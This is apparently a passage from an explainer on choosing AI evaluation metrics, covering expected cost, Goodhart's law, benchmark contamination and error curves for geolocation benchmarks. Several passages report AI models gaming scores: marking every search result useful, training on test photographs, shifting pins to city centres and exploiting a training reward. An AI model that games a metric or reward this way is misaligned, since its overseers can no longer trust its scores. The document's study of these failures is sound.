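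When some mistakes are worse than others, Maier-Hein and colleagues generally recommend expected cost, which averages the cost of each mistake over the test. The archive calculation does the same and adds the cost of manual checks. Their framework is less useful for pins or piano tuners because it covers only answers that fall into categories, though they planned to add numerical estimates later.

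It's hard to show that such a framework leads to good metrics, since nobody has a list of the right ones. Maier-Hein and colleagues relied mainly on agreement within a consortium of more than 70 experts, reached through repeated rounds of surveys and workshops. In the final round, no more than 7 per cent disagreed with any part. They also collected public comments and applied the framework to real tasks. These checks make serious oversights less likely, but they don't rule out mistakes that the experts share.

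Schneider and colleagues use a more direct test, checking whether a metric ranks models in the same order as their earnings would. One case is a wind farm that sells electricity a day ahead and may pay a penalty if its forecast is wrong. For the usual metrics, the median rank correlation with earnings ranged from −0.24 to 0.09, where 1 would mean the same order. Two metrics the researchers built from assumed costs of acting on a forecast reached 0.16.

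The improvement is small, and both metrics had negative correlations in some of the repeated tests. Writing down costs seems to help, but costs assumed for a general class of decisions may still poorly predict the results of a particular decision. Someone who knows the actual decision should use the costs of that decision.

### Does every metric decay once people optimise for it?

A common objection is that choosing a metric carefully achieves little, because any metric stops working once developers aim for it. This is known as Goodhart's law. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) recounts that the economist Charles Goodhart noticed that statistical patterns in monetary policy tended to break down when governments used them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later extended the idea to measures in general.

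Good evidence for this includes the models that did worse on new mathematics problems than on GSM8K, and those that learned to mark every search result as useful. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds that repeated testing can fit a model to a benchmark even if the questions never leak, because developers keep the changes that raise the score.

The harm this does depends on the kind of error in the score. Suppose 1,000 systems differ in skill with a standard deviation of 100 GeoScore points, and ten of them, no better than average, have gained 600 points each by training on the test photographs. The best of the other 990 would be about 320 points above average, so the ten would probably take most or all of the top ten places. Choosing the highest scorer would be no better than picking at random. If each system's score instead had a random error of 20 points, the ranking would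 still be useful.

According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), selecting by a score keeps helping if extreme scores mostly reflect extreme ability, but if they mostly reflect extreme errors in the score, further selection stops helping and can make the true result worse.

The objection is weaker when the report that scores best is also the one someone wants. A developer who trains a system to minimise the archivist's time will make it file carefully and refer doubtful photographs, which is the purpose of the metric. An auditor also wants the simulated attacker to optimise for close pins. In both cases the test photographs can leak and need replacing, but the scoring rule can stay. GLS is more vulnerable because a system can move its pins to city centres and keep its score while getting worse at finding streets.

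The usual remedies concern the questions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends keeping a private test set, adding new examples regularly, and reporting when each model's training data ends. *From Pixels to Places* includes 220 photographs and addresses that the researchers collected themselves for this reason. However, outsiders can't check a private set for errors, and testing a company's model over the internet means sending the company the photographs.

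Other remedies compare the score with the outcome people care about. *Better Call Reward* (2026) tracks the correlation between the reward used in training and the true reward, which should stay near 1 and falls if the model starts exploiting the training reward. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) measures how often an automated judge passes work that failed. Both need some true outcomes, which are usually expensive to collect. An archive could check a random 50 of the automatically filed photographs each month and compare the error rate with the one the benchmark predicted.

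### One headline number or several?

A single metric helps people choose between models because it gives them one ranking. Naming it in advance also stops developers from advertising whichever result looks best. If a new system is no better than the old one, and each of ten independent metrics has a 5 per cent chance of showing a "significant" gain by luck, there is about a 40 per cent chance that at least one will. The chance is lower for real metrics because they overlap, but developers could still be tempted to report only the best result.

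A single metric rarely covers everything that matters, so there is a case for using several. Maier-Hein and colleagues recommend combining metrics from different families that make up for each other's weaknesses. Schneider and colleagues want benchmarks without a fixed purpose to use a variety of cost-based metrics, each for a different kind of decision. *Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research* (2026) describes a workshop on medical AI whose participants also said it is widely recognised that no single metric fully captures a system's performance.

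These positions are more compatible than they seem. When the use is known, the average cost should be the main metric, and the other metrics should help explain it. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) similarly pairs a primary metric for each purpose with complementary ones, and adds that a cost analysis is still necessary. *Metric Hub* (2026), a guide to checking medical data, urges users to record why they chose each metric and which thresholds they set. This record lets others check whether the main metric changed after the results came in.

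A general geolocation benchmark has no single use, so its designers can't know how much an error of each size matters. They should publish the whole error curve, which shows the share of pins within each distance of the true location. Anyone can use it to calculate the average of any score that depends only on distance. If one system's curve is higher at every distance, that system does better under every score that falls with distance, so the ranking doesn't depend on which of those scores is used. The curves for GPT-5-mini with and without web search cross between 1 km and 25 km, so which version is better depends on how close a pin must be to be useful.
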